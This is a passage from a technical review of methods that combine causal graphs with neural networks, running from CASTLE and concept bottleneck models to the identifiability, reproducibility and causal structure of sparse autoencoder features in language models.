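Predicting the inputs is a side task meant to help the network predict Y. If Y and some other variable depend on the same causes in similar ways, the shared layers can learn the pattern from both. An older method, the supervised autoencoder, trains a network to reproduce every input, including pure noise. In CASTLE, the other variables contain no information about a noise input, so the penalty V pushes the weights in its sub-network towards zero, and only inputs with neighbours in the graph stay in the side task.

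In a simulated system with nine inputs, CASTLE had the lowest prediction error of ten methods, but only by a small margin. Its error was 0.77 with 500 rows and 0.68 with 5,000, against next-best errors of 0.79 and 0.69. In a linear version, the gap was wider with 1,000 rows (1.04 against 1.16), but with 50,000 rows CASTLE only tied with a standard penalty on large weights. Adding up to 100 noise inputs to other simulated systems worsened the supervised autoencoder's performance but not CASTLE's.

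Kyono and colleagues also used real datasets, seven of which are in the table. It shows squared error for the first five (lower is better) and AUROC for the last two (higher is better). The baseline, early stopping, ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling.

| Dataset | Early stopping | Best other method | CASTLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.123 |
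| Facebook posts | 0.758 | 0.372 | 0.246 |
| Student performance | 0.416 | 0.228 | 0.200 |
| Bioconcentration | 0.359 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Community crime | 0.536 | 0.327 | 0.326 |
| Diabetes | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| Las Vegas hotel ratings | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.595 |

The CASTLE paper describes its method as an improvement on every dataset, but adding noise to the inputs did slightly better on the hotel ratings. Several of the other gains are much smaller than the variation between runs. Still, no single alternative came close to CASTLE across all the datasets, so CASTLE seems to be a good regulariser.

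It is unclear whether the method works because it finds the right graph. Removing the acyclicity term raised the error on student performance from 0.200 to 0.338, so the term helps, but it would restrict the weights even if the graph's arrows pointed the wrong way. When Kyono and colleagues instead removed L, the term that trains the network to predict the inputs from one another, the error rose only to 0.212. Without L, nothing trains the network to learn a graph among the inputs, yet it kept nearly all of the improvement over early stopping. On the Boston data, however, removing L made the network worse than early stopping alone.

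The direct evidence about the graph comes from simulations, because the real datasets had no true graph to compare with. In simulations where Y had causes, CASTLE gave those causes larger average weights than it gave the effects of Y.

### When an effect predicts better than a cause

Kyono and colleagues concede that the graph CASTLE learns may differ from the true one. If an effect of Y predicts Y much better than Y's causes do, CASTLE will use the effect. They accept this because their goal is better prediction rather than causal discovery.

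The effect does not even need to be much better. Take World A from earlier, X₁ → Y → X₂, in which X₂ is a symptom of the outcome. Suppose that we standardise the variables, as CASTLE does, and use its linear version with plenty of data and a small β. These are the error variances for the true graph and its reverse:

| Graph | X₁ | Y, counted twice | X₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y → X₂ (true) | 1 | 2 × 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.33 |
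| X₂ → Y → X₁ | 1/2 | 2 × 1/3 | 1 | 2.17 |

CASTLE would give a better score to the reversed graph, in which the symptom causes the outcome. If the error on Y counted only once, the two graphs would score equally, as they should. The extra prediction term favours the input that predicts Y better, here X₂. Training the predictor and the graph together can therefore produce a worse graph than causal discovery alone.

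### Letting people correct the graph

One response is to have a person check the arrows. Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, start from a CASTLE network and extract its graph. CASTLE's penalties shrink weights without making them exactly zero, and on census data with 15 variables the raw graph had all 210 possible arrows, one in each direction between every pair. They therefore keep an arrow from i to k only if

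wᵢₖ > wₖᵢ and wᵢₖ > τ

where τ is a threshold. An expert looks at the resulting graph and deletes any arrows that make no sense. The method sets the corresponding first-layer weights to zero, trains the network further and shows the expert the new graph, until the expert has no more objections. Experts can forbid an arrow this way, but they can't force the network to use one.

The census task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Russo and Toni chose τ by how well the network predicted, which left 46 arrows, including some from income to age and sex. Acting as the experts themselves, they used common sense to delete the arrows into age, sex, race and native country. With 20,000 rows of training data, the AUROC was 0.76 for plain CASTLE and 0.86 for both the 46-arrow graph and the corrected one.

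Russo and Toni present the last figure as good news, since the network became more sensible without predicting any worse. It also means that the network predicted just as well with a graph in which income causes age as with one in which it doesn't. This is expected, because only arrows into income determine which inputs the income predictor can use, and they deleted none of those. The whole improvement over CASTLE came from pruning weak arrows, before anyone had corrected the graph.

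Simulations gave a similar result. Giving the method a fifth of the true arrows helped it recover the rest when data were scarce, but the prediction error did not change significantly.

### Building the layers from the graph

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, learn the graph first and then design the network around it. Their causality-informed network takes four steps:

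1. Learn a DAG with a method like NOTEARS, and let experts add, delete or reverse arrows.
2. Sort the variables into roots (only outgoing arrows), leaves (only incoming arrows) and intermediate variables (both). Drop any variable with no arrows.
3. Use the roots as inputs. Make the network predict the intermediate variables, layer by layer in causal order, and then the leaves.
4. Train on the errors for all the predicted variables. Where two of these errors pull the shared weights in opposite directions, remove the conflicting part.

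In the commuter example, such a network would take rain and oversleeping as inputs, predict traffic, and then predict lateness. It would not use the actual traffic even if someone had measured it, which seems wasteful when the goal is accurate prediction.

Even so, the networks predicted well. Their error on the Boston house prices was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for CASTLE and 0.093 for Russo and Toni's method with the same expert-edited graph. On community crime, the errors were 0.318, 0.380 and 0.368, respectively.

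Those results depend heavily on the experts. With the Boston graph as the algorithm found it, the error was 0.187, worse than CASTLE or early stopping alone (0.117). Deleting three arrows and adding one lowered the error to about 0.091. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct causal knowledge improves prediction.

A simpler explanation is that the edits increased the number of inputs from five to eight. The network's inputs are the roots of the graph. Two of the deleted arrows pointed into a neighbourhood's access to highways and the third pointed into its share of "lower status" residents, so deleting them turned both variables into roots. The added arrow ran from the crime rate to the house price, which brought in the crime rate, a variable the network had previously dropped. To separate the two explanations, one would have to give the original network the same three extra inputs without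 claiming anything about what causes them.

The network's design can also require changes to the graph. In data on wine quality, the algorithm found arrows from quality to chemical measurements. Zhang and colleagues say they reversed one arrow before the first test because quality would otherwise have been a root, which the network can't predict. The reversal makes sense for wine, but the design would have required it even if the original arrow had been right. In a medical dataset that records only a disease and its symptoms, the network couldn't use the true graph to predict the disease, because the disease would be a root.

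### Hidden variables between causes and effects

In *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) try to use a network's hidden layers to recover hidden causal steps when the overall direction of causation is known. In cancer, for example, mutations disrupt proteins that pass signals through a cell, and the signals change the activity of genes. Biologists can measure the mutations and the gene activity, but usually not the proteins.

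A mutation can strike at any stage, so their network feeds the inputs x into every hidden layer as well as the first. Layer i is

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = φ([h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, x]Wᵢ + bᵢ)

where φ is a nonlinear function and the square brackets join the previous layer's values and the inputs into one list. A penalty pushes most weights close to zero. Young and colleagues then interpret the remaining hidden neurons as unmeasured variables and the large weights as arrows.

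They tested this on simulated data with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and seven hidden variables. A hidden variable counted as found if some neuron affected nearly the same set of outputs. The table includes a redundant input network trained by random mutation and selection, called "evolved" here, instead of by the usual gradient method:

| Data | Network | Prediction error | F1 for hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|
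| Linear, very noisy | Redundant input | 9.19 | 0.74 |
| Linear, very noisy | Ordinary | 9.31 | 0.37 |
| Logical rules | Redundant input | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Logical rules | Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Logical rules | Redundant input, evolved | 0.41 | 0.55 |

On the linear data, two networks had nearly the same error, but one recovered the hidden structure twice as well as the other. On the logical rules, the network with the lowest error recovered the structure worst. In these direct comparisons, better prediction often didn't indicate a more accurate graph.

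The F1 scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Young and colleagues used the true graph, which a biologist would not have, to choose the threshold that separates arrows from negligible weights. Their theoretical result, that the best possible fit recovers the true hidden structure, also rests on strong assumptions. It requires that the inputs do not affect one another and that no hidden common cause affects both inputs and outputs. It also requires the fitted graph itself to satisfy versions of the Markov and faithfulness conditions, which is a good part of what one would want to prove.

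### Concept bottlenecks with a causal graph

These designs need inputs that are already meaningful. For images, researchers can use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts from the pixels and then predicts the outcome from those concepts. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and get a new prediction of the outcome.

In a standard concept bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the outcome. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* that this can mislead people. If "cough" and "smoker" both feed into a diagnosis of lung cancer, a reader may conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk. An earlier model by Dominici and colleagues, the causal concept graph model, also connects the concepts to one another, but De Felice and colleagues object that it captures only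 associations.

De Felice and colleagues learn the graph before training the predictor. They run GES on the concept labels and then ask a language model about each edge that GES leaves without a direction. The language model can choose a direction or delete the edge. Each concept with parents in the graph is then a weighted sum of them:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) Vⱼ

Here j runs over the parents of i. The weights θᵢⱼ(x) are not fixed, because another network computes them afresh from each image x.

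On standard test networks with known graphs, this procedure made far fewer mistakes than the "everything causes the outcome" graph. Using the language model cut the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7 for Sachs, a protein network, but left it at 22 for Hailfinder, a weather network. As with other tests of this kind, the published graphs may have been in the language model's training data.

De Felice and colleagues' model was about as accurate as unrestricted networks. Its accuracy was also about the same with the learned graph as with the true one, which they take as further support for the learned graph. But they also prove that the model can approximate any function regardless of the graph, so it should reach similar accuracy even with a wrong graph. This comparison therefore can't validate the learned graph.

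Their tests of interventions on concepts are more informative. The first replaced predicted concepts with the true values, starting at the top of the graph, and measured accuracy on the variables further down. Their model improved faster than the others. However, supplying a true value corrects the model's information without changing anything in the world. Someone who learns that a patient has bronchitis should raise their estimate that the patient smokes, and a model that passes corrections only from cause to effect can't do that. The test doesn't reveal this weakness because it scores only the variables further down.

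The second test used coloured digits. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in testing. Every model failed at first. When De Felice and colleagues supplied the correct digit, their model identified odd and even numbers about 90% of the time, improving more than any other model. GES had found an arrow between colour and parity, consistent with the training data, and the language model had deleted it. The improvement came from background knowledge that colour doesn't determine parity, which no amount of the training data would have supplied.

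For the third test, on fairness, De Felice and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and invented a biased hiring rule in which "attractive" affects "qualified", and "qualified" and "pointy nose" determine "should be hired". They then fixed "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected the hiring decision. The effect was 0.0% in their model and between 11.8% and 21.9% in three others.

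### Can the prediction bypass the graph?

That zero follows from the design, since fixing "qualified" blocks the only path from "attractive" to the decision. But the photograph has another way to reach the decision. If we set "qualified" and "pointy nose" to 1, the formula for "should be hired" becomes

θ₁(x) + θ₂(x)

and both weights depend on the photograph x. The network could give larger weights to attractive faces, and the test would still show zero because it changes the concept "attractive" and leaves the photograph alone. A better test would edit the photograph and hold the two concepts fixed.

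De Felice and colleagues provide evidence that information does travel this way. When they removed some of the concepts from the Asia data, an ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell to 56.0%, but their model still reached 70.8%, close to the 71.0% of a network with no bottleneck. They present this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy, but it also means that the model can recover most of the information the missing concepts would have supplied without showing the user where it came from.

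In a causality-informed network, all the roots feed into one shared hidden layer, so a root with no path to the outcome in the graph can still influence the prediction. Zhang and colleagues say their design strictly preserves the direction of every arrow. It does preserve the order of the layers, but it doesn't enforce the absence of an arrow, which is often more useful to know about. For example, an auditor who sees no path from race to a loan decision would want to be sure that race has no influence on it.

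CASTLE is stricter about arrows into Y, because once Russo and Toni's method sets the weights from an input to zero, the sub-network for Y can't use that input. The network doesn't use the arrows among the inputs when it makes a prediction, because only the sub-network for Y runs. If the graph shows X₁ → X₂ and we raise X₁, X₂ doesn't change. To find out how a higher income would affect the score, the loan applicant would have to run the other sub-networks as well, in causal order, and trust that each had learned a causal relation rather than a correlation.

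## When learned features can serve as causal variables

An ordinary language model lacks the named variables of a concept bottleneck, where someone labelled the concepts and trained the network to predict them. Each layer computes thousands of activations, and a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so a graph with one node per activation would explain little. Researchers therefore have to decide what the nodes are before they can draw causal arrows between them.

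### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has activations. It gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations, which works as long as few features are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. Write h for the activations at one layer and z for the strengths of the features:

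```
z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)      encoder: from activations to features
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec         decoder: from features back to activations
```

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned offsets. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and ĥ adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises the average of

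‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty that pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 activations at each layer.

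The features come without names, so a language model usually writes a description of each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

The number of features researchers choose affects which concepts they find. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* that a larger dictionary of features tends to split a general concept into specialised ones, so features for corgis and greyhounds may replace a feature for dogs.

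### Why the data cannot choose the axes

Suppose that a layer encodes two concepts, sentiment (Z₁) and topic (Z₂), as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

U = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and V = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

U and V each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. They are also jointly Gaussian, so they are independent, and the pair (U, V) has the same distribution as (Z₁, Z₂). The same is true for a rotation by any other angle. We therefore can't use the data, however much we collect, to choose sentiment and topic over U and V.

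The choice of axes changes the causal graph, though. Suppose the network's prediction is Ŷ = Z₁. The graph has one arrow into Ŷ with the original variables and two with the rotated variables, where Ŷ = (U − V)/√2. Both graphs describe the computation correctly, because changing U or V changes Ŷ. Labeling U "sentiment" would be an error, since one more unit of U adds 0.71 units of sentiment and 0.71 units of topic.

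Variables are identifiable if the evidence and assumptions determine them up to a stated equivalence class, which here contains sets of variables instead of graphs. If the sets in a class differ only in the order and scale of their variables, each learned variable still matches one concept. A learned variable may be a mixture of several concepts if the sets can differ by any invertible linear transformation, including any rotation.

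The problem also affects non-Gaussian variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many models whose variables mix the original ones produce the same distribution of observations. Converting each variable to a Gaussian, rotating the Gaussians, and converting back gives one such model. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

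The theorem allows arbitrary ways of generating the data, but real data may have structure that favours the right variables. If we know that the concepts are independent and combine linearly, we can use non-Gaussian distributions to identify the axes, much as LiNGAM uses them to identify causal directions. For example, if Z₁ and Z₂ were independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, the rotated variables U and V would be dependent, because U would be zero exactly when V was not. But concepts in text are rarely independent. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers only independent variables, and expects a similar result for dependent ones.

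SAEs rely on sparsity to choose the axes, and whether this works depends on how often concepts occur together. If only sentiment is present, with strength 1, representing it takes a total strength of 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated axes (0.71 on each), so the sparsity penalty favours the original axes. If both concepts are present with strength 1, representing them takes a total of 2 on the original axes but 1.41 on U alone. For an SAE trained on concepts that always occur together in this way, the penalty would therefore favour the mixture.

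Some guarantees hold under stronger conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that SAEs recover the true features if the features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. However, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recovering feature strengths requires conditions such as little overlap between directions, and it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet them. The usual encoder may also be too simple to find the best strengths, even when the directions are known.

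### Information that can settle the axes

In causal representation learning, researchers assume that hidden variables people could name produce the observations through an unknown function, and they ask when that function can be inverted. They look for extra information or assumptions that make the hidden variables identifiable. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) mentions datasets from different environments and data from interventions as sources of such information. Other work uses paired observations in which few variables change, or sequences over time.

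The rotation example shows how each of these can help:

| Extra information | Example | Effect on the rotated variables |
|---|---|---|
| Several environments | In a second dataset, Z₁ has variance 4 | U and V have a covariance of −1.5 there |
| Interventions | Someone holds Z₁ at 0 | U and V become equal |
| Sparse changes | Two observations differ only in Z₁ | U and V both change |
| Time | Successive values have a correlation of 0.9 for Z₁ and 0.1 for Z₂ | U has a correlation of −0.4 with the next value of V |

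In the first row, only the original variables are uncorrelated in both datasets, so a researcher who knows that the concepts are independent in both can reject the rotation. The order, sign and scale of the variables remain undetermined. Each row needs a similar assumption. For example, if the second environment also made sentiment and topic depend on each other, the covariance of −1.5 would no longer be a reason to reject U and V.

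### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of sparse changes to language models. The method uses the difference between the activations for two texts. For example, two descriptions of round-framed glasses may differ in colour, texture and how flattering the glasses are. The difference then involves three concepts, although each description involves five.

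With δ for the difference in activations, the encoder and decoder are

```
c = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e      estimated changes in the concepts
δ̂ = W_d c + b_d             reconstructed difference
```

Training minimises the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖², subject to a limit on the average number of non-zero entries in c. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

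Suppose that activations depend linearly on concepts, that the layer has at least as many activations as there are changing concepts, and that the changes cover every direction. Then accurate reconstruction alone determines the changes up to an invertible linear transformation. If the sparsity limit also equals the true average number of changes, any mixture of concepts would need more non-zero entries than the limit allows, so the changes are determined up to order and scale.

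The second stage requires that, for each concept k, every other concept changes in at least one pair where k stays the same. With only sentiment and topic, each must sometimes change without the other. With three concepts, none has to change alone, since it is enough to have some pairs that change the first and second, some that change the second and third, and some that change the first and third.

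Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use sentiment and topic to show what happens when this condition fails. If every pair of texts differs in both, by varying amounts, the true description always has two non-zero entries. Almost any rotated description also has two, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true one. The method may still reconstruct the differences perfectly, but its learned variables may not be sentiment and topic. It would help to add some pairs of film reviews that differ only in sentiment and others that differ only in topic, but not to collect more pairs that differ in both.

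In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues measured how closely learned variables matched labelled concepts. A score of 1 means a perfect match up to order and scale. Gemma Scope is a published collection of SAEs, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
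| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The result in the second row is impressive, but the theory should work best there because at most one of the two concepts changes within any pair, even though they are correlated across texts. On TruthfulQA, a set of real questions, the advantage over Gemma Scope is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and on refusal it is smaller than that variation. The guarantee depends on its assumptions, and it is hard to check how many concepts change between two ordinary paragraphs.

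### What a claim about a feature needs to specify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues think that interpretability research often goes wrong because its claims are vague. They ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the intervention that would define it, and the equivalence class of explanations that fit their evidence equally well. For a feature labelled "harmful request", the quantity might be the average change in how often the model refuses, and the intervention might be setting the feature to zero on a given set of prompts. The equivalence class would contain every other account of the feature that predicts the same results.

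Their main example is a model that refuses some requests and complies with others. It separates three questions, which correspond to the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy:

| | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
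| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The distinction between predicting refusal and causing it matters for safety because a direction that predicts refusal almost perfectly may have no effect on it. Even a direction that reliably produces refusal on current prompts may fail on future ones, such as new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

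Anyone with access to a network can test a counterfactual claim about its raw activations by rerunning the same prompt with the same random seed and a different activation, and seeing whether the model refuses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, which seems too strong for claims of this kind. Claims about concepts are much harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, we would need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm. Because of the rotation problem, we may not be able to identify that change from activations alone.

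They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to assert more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use without a causal meaning. Still, it suggests that readers should check the method before accepting what the verb implies.

### How reproducible SAE features are

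Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, so sparsity alone does not determine the axes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). In an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE trained on Pythia 160M. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so a good description does not indicate that another run would find the same feature.

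Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares SAEs with about 60 active features at a time:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
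| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features for TopK, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable features mattered less, since removing four times as many of them as stable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

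Gerasimov and colleagues' most interesting finding is that the unstable features change individually from run to run but together span much the same subspace each time. We would expect this if each run produced different axes for the same plane, as in the rotation example. They reproduced the pattern in artificial data, where SAEs reliably recovered features with independent directions but not 20 features that shared a plane. They caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same origin.

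A stable feature can still be wrong, just as a stable bootstrapped arrow can. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a mistake that every run may share. If an SAE has fewer features than the network and some of the network's features are correlated, the SAE mixes parts of the correlated features. Mixing them lowers the reconstruction error, so changing the seed would not necessarily expose the mistake. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models.

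Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can recover features poorly even when the features are uncorrelated. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features to learn. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, largely the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right variables.

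### Good scores on random structure

Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text contains many simple patterns, and a random network preserves many of them. However, features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few.

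Stability is a better test here than how well descriptions of the features score. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but descriptions of the features could still score well.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model. In their "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, such baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

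These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because the soft-frozen version still has a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that point. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. On another type of SAE, the variance explained fell from 85% to 58%. Training therefore does improve the features, but the usual scores are poor measures of how much. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

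### When a feature need not be unique

One could reply that none of this matters if the features are useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as one practical way to divide up the activations, and Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen tasks. An engineer who wants to detect harmful requests may not care whether another seed would have produced different features.

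This reply is right for prediction, because a linear classifier can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights, so it works equally well with sentiment and topic or with U and V. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that classification needs the variables only up to an invertible linear transformation. They suggest that steering, which means changing activations to influence the output, may need only the right group of related features, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires each feature separately.

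The reply also holds for the measured effect of a particular change. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, picked features whose weights pointed to a coherent set of words, such as variants of "freezer", and set them to zero one at a time. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the feature's main word more than zeroing a matched feature did. This result is partly due to the selection, since they chose the features for their connection to those words. But zeroing the features did change the output, and that effect doesn't depend on whether the feature is unique.

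Steering can improve as identifiability worsens. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more dimensions than there were changing concepts, it matched the true concepts substantially less well but steered more accurately. This result fits poorly with their argument that reliable steering depends on identifiability.

Side effects are a more serious problem for steering. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one unit of the first also adds half a unit to any measurement along the second's direction. Miller and colleagues reduce this interference by penalising overlap between directions. After training with the penalty, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a maths problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. But the penalty can't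 identify the concepts, because U and V are at right angles, just as sentiment and topic are.

The pragmatic reply is less convincing when people expect a result to hold under new conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that success on a test generalises only if the test rules out other internal explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. Suppose that sentiment and topic always vary together in the test data. Steering along U would then appear to change only sentiment, and the change in topic would show up only on texts where the two vary separately. Testing on such texts would reveal the problem without any theorem, so researchers can find reliable features without identifiability, but identifiability has the advantage of helping them choose which texts to test.

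Uniqueness matters most when the features become named nodes in a causal graph. An engineer can use U to steer a model without knowing what it represents, but an arrow from "sentiment" to the prediction is a claim about sentiment. If training with another seed would have produced a different mixture, the arrow may correctly describe the effect of changing that node but not the effect of sentiment.

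## Causal graphs over features inside a network

Even when another training run would reproduce the same features, researchers still have to learn which features affect which others. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, made an early attempt to do this for image classifiers. They trained small autoencoders at several depths of a network. Each autoencoder compresses the activations into feature maps, which show where in the picture a feature is present, and then rebuilds the activations from the maps. The training loss penalised differences between the original and rebuilt activations, and it penalised changes in the network's final classification much more heavily when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals.

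They then fitted a Bayesian network, a DAG in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents:

1. Run the classifier on many images, setting each feature map to zero with probability 0.1.
2. Summarise every map by its average, recorded only as high or low.
3. Draw an arrow to each feature from every feature at the previous depth.
4. Estimate the probability tables from the recorded runs.

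The order of the layers fixes the arrows, so this involves no causal discovery. The data determine only the arrows' strengths. Those strengths come partly from real experiments, because step 1 changes the activations and lets the rest of the network respond.

The effect of a feature's value x on a class is P(class | do(feature = x)) − P(class). If the classifier reports a pedestrian in 90% of runs when a feature is set to a high value, and in 70% of ordinary runs, the effect is 0.2. In one pedestrian detector, a feature for the outline of a person had an average effect of 0.097 and a feature for feet had an average effect of only 0.0007, so the detector seems to make little use of feet.

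However, the averages discard a lot of information. A head above a body and a head beside one can give the same averages, but the next layer may treat them differently. An earlier feature could then affect a later one in a way the intermediate averages don't capture, and the graph has no arrow for that effect. Harradon and colleagues don't report comparing the fitted effects with new interventions, which would have shown how much this matters.

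### Learning the arrows from recorded activations

More recent methods try to learn the arrows as well. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, do this for a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With x for the activations at one layer and z for the features, they assume

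```
x_t = G z_t
z_t = B₁ z_{t−1} + B₂ z_{t−2} + … + M z_t + ε_t
```

G turns features into activations. Each non-zero entry in a B matrix is a time-delayed arrow from a feature at an earlier token to a feature at token t. Each non-zero entry in M is an instantaneous arrow between two features at the same token. The term ε is independent noise. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus penalties on the absolute size of the noise and of the entries in the B matrices and M. The noise penalty is equivalent to assuming that the noise is non-Gaussian, which Song and colleagues chose because Gaussian noise would determine the features only up to a rotation.

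They prove that the data determine the graph, and the features up to order and scale, under several conditions. The arrows must be sparse, the past must influence the features in sufficiently varied ways, and no two features joined by an instantaneous arrow may have the same time-delayed causes. The features must also have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere. The version they trained on a language model keeps only the most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't meet the last condition.

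On simulated data that fit the model, the method recovered up to 1,024 features, with an average correlation of about 0.9 to the true ones, while an older method ran out of memory above 200 features. Song and colleagues then applied it to Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of text, 3,072 features and delays of up to 20 tokens. They found arrows from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them and, in legal texts, from "appeals" to "affirmed".

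To check the method, they chose three patterns known to occur in the text and divided the coefficient for each by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The new method scored 19.95 for legal texts, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for e-mails, compared with 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The score favours the new method because its penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which lowers the standard deviation and raises the score even if the coefficient of interest stays the same. A strong correlation can also produce as high a score as a causal effect.

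Many of the features are also hard to name. In the published examples, feature 2592 stands for court locations in one arrow and for "research", "magazine" or "module" in others.

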